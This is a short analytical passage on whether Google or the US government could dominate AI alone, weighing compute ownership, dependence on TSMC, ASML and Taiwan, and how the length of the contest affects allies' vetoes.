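Google comes closest to holding several inputs at once. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, designs its own chips, and has a frontier laboratory, a vast amount of user data and large profits. But about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes paying customers, and it still needs TSMC to make its chips. To dominate AI alone, Google would have to keep that compute for itself, get far more than its rivals could, and stop its best models and methods from leaking. The US government would also have to allow this.

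The American government is a more plausible candidate, because most of the world's compute is already on its territory. It would need legal authority to direct that compute, enough electricity to run it, stocks of the metals China could withhold, and a way to stop China from copying its models. It would also depend on its allies for new chips. Replacing most of Taiwan's leading-edge output could take five to ten years, and replacing ASML might take longer.

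How much the allies' vetoes matter depends on how long the contest lasts. If automated research using chips already installed produced a decisive advance within a year, the United States could act alone, because a Dutch or Taiwanese refusal would come too late to matter. If the contest lasted ten years, those chips would become obsolete, and the United States would need several new generations of chips from Taiwan.
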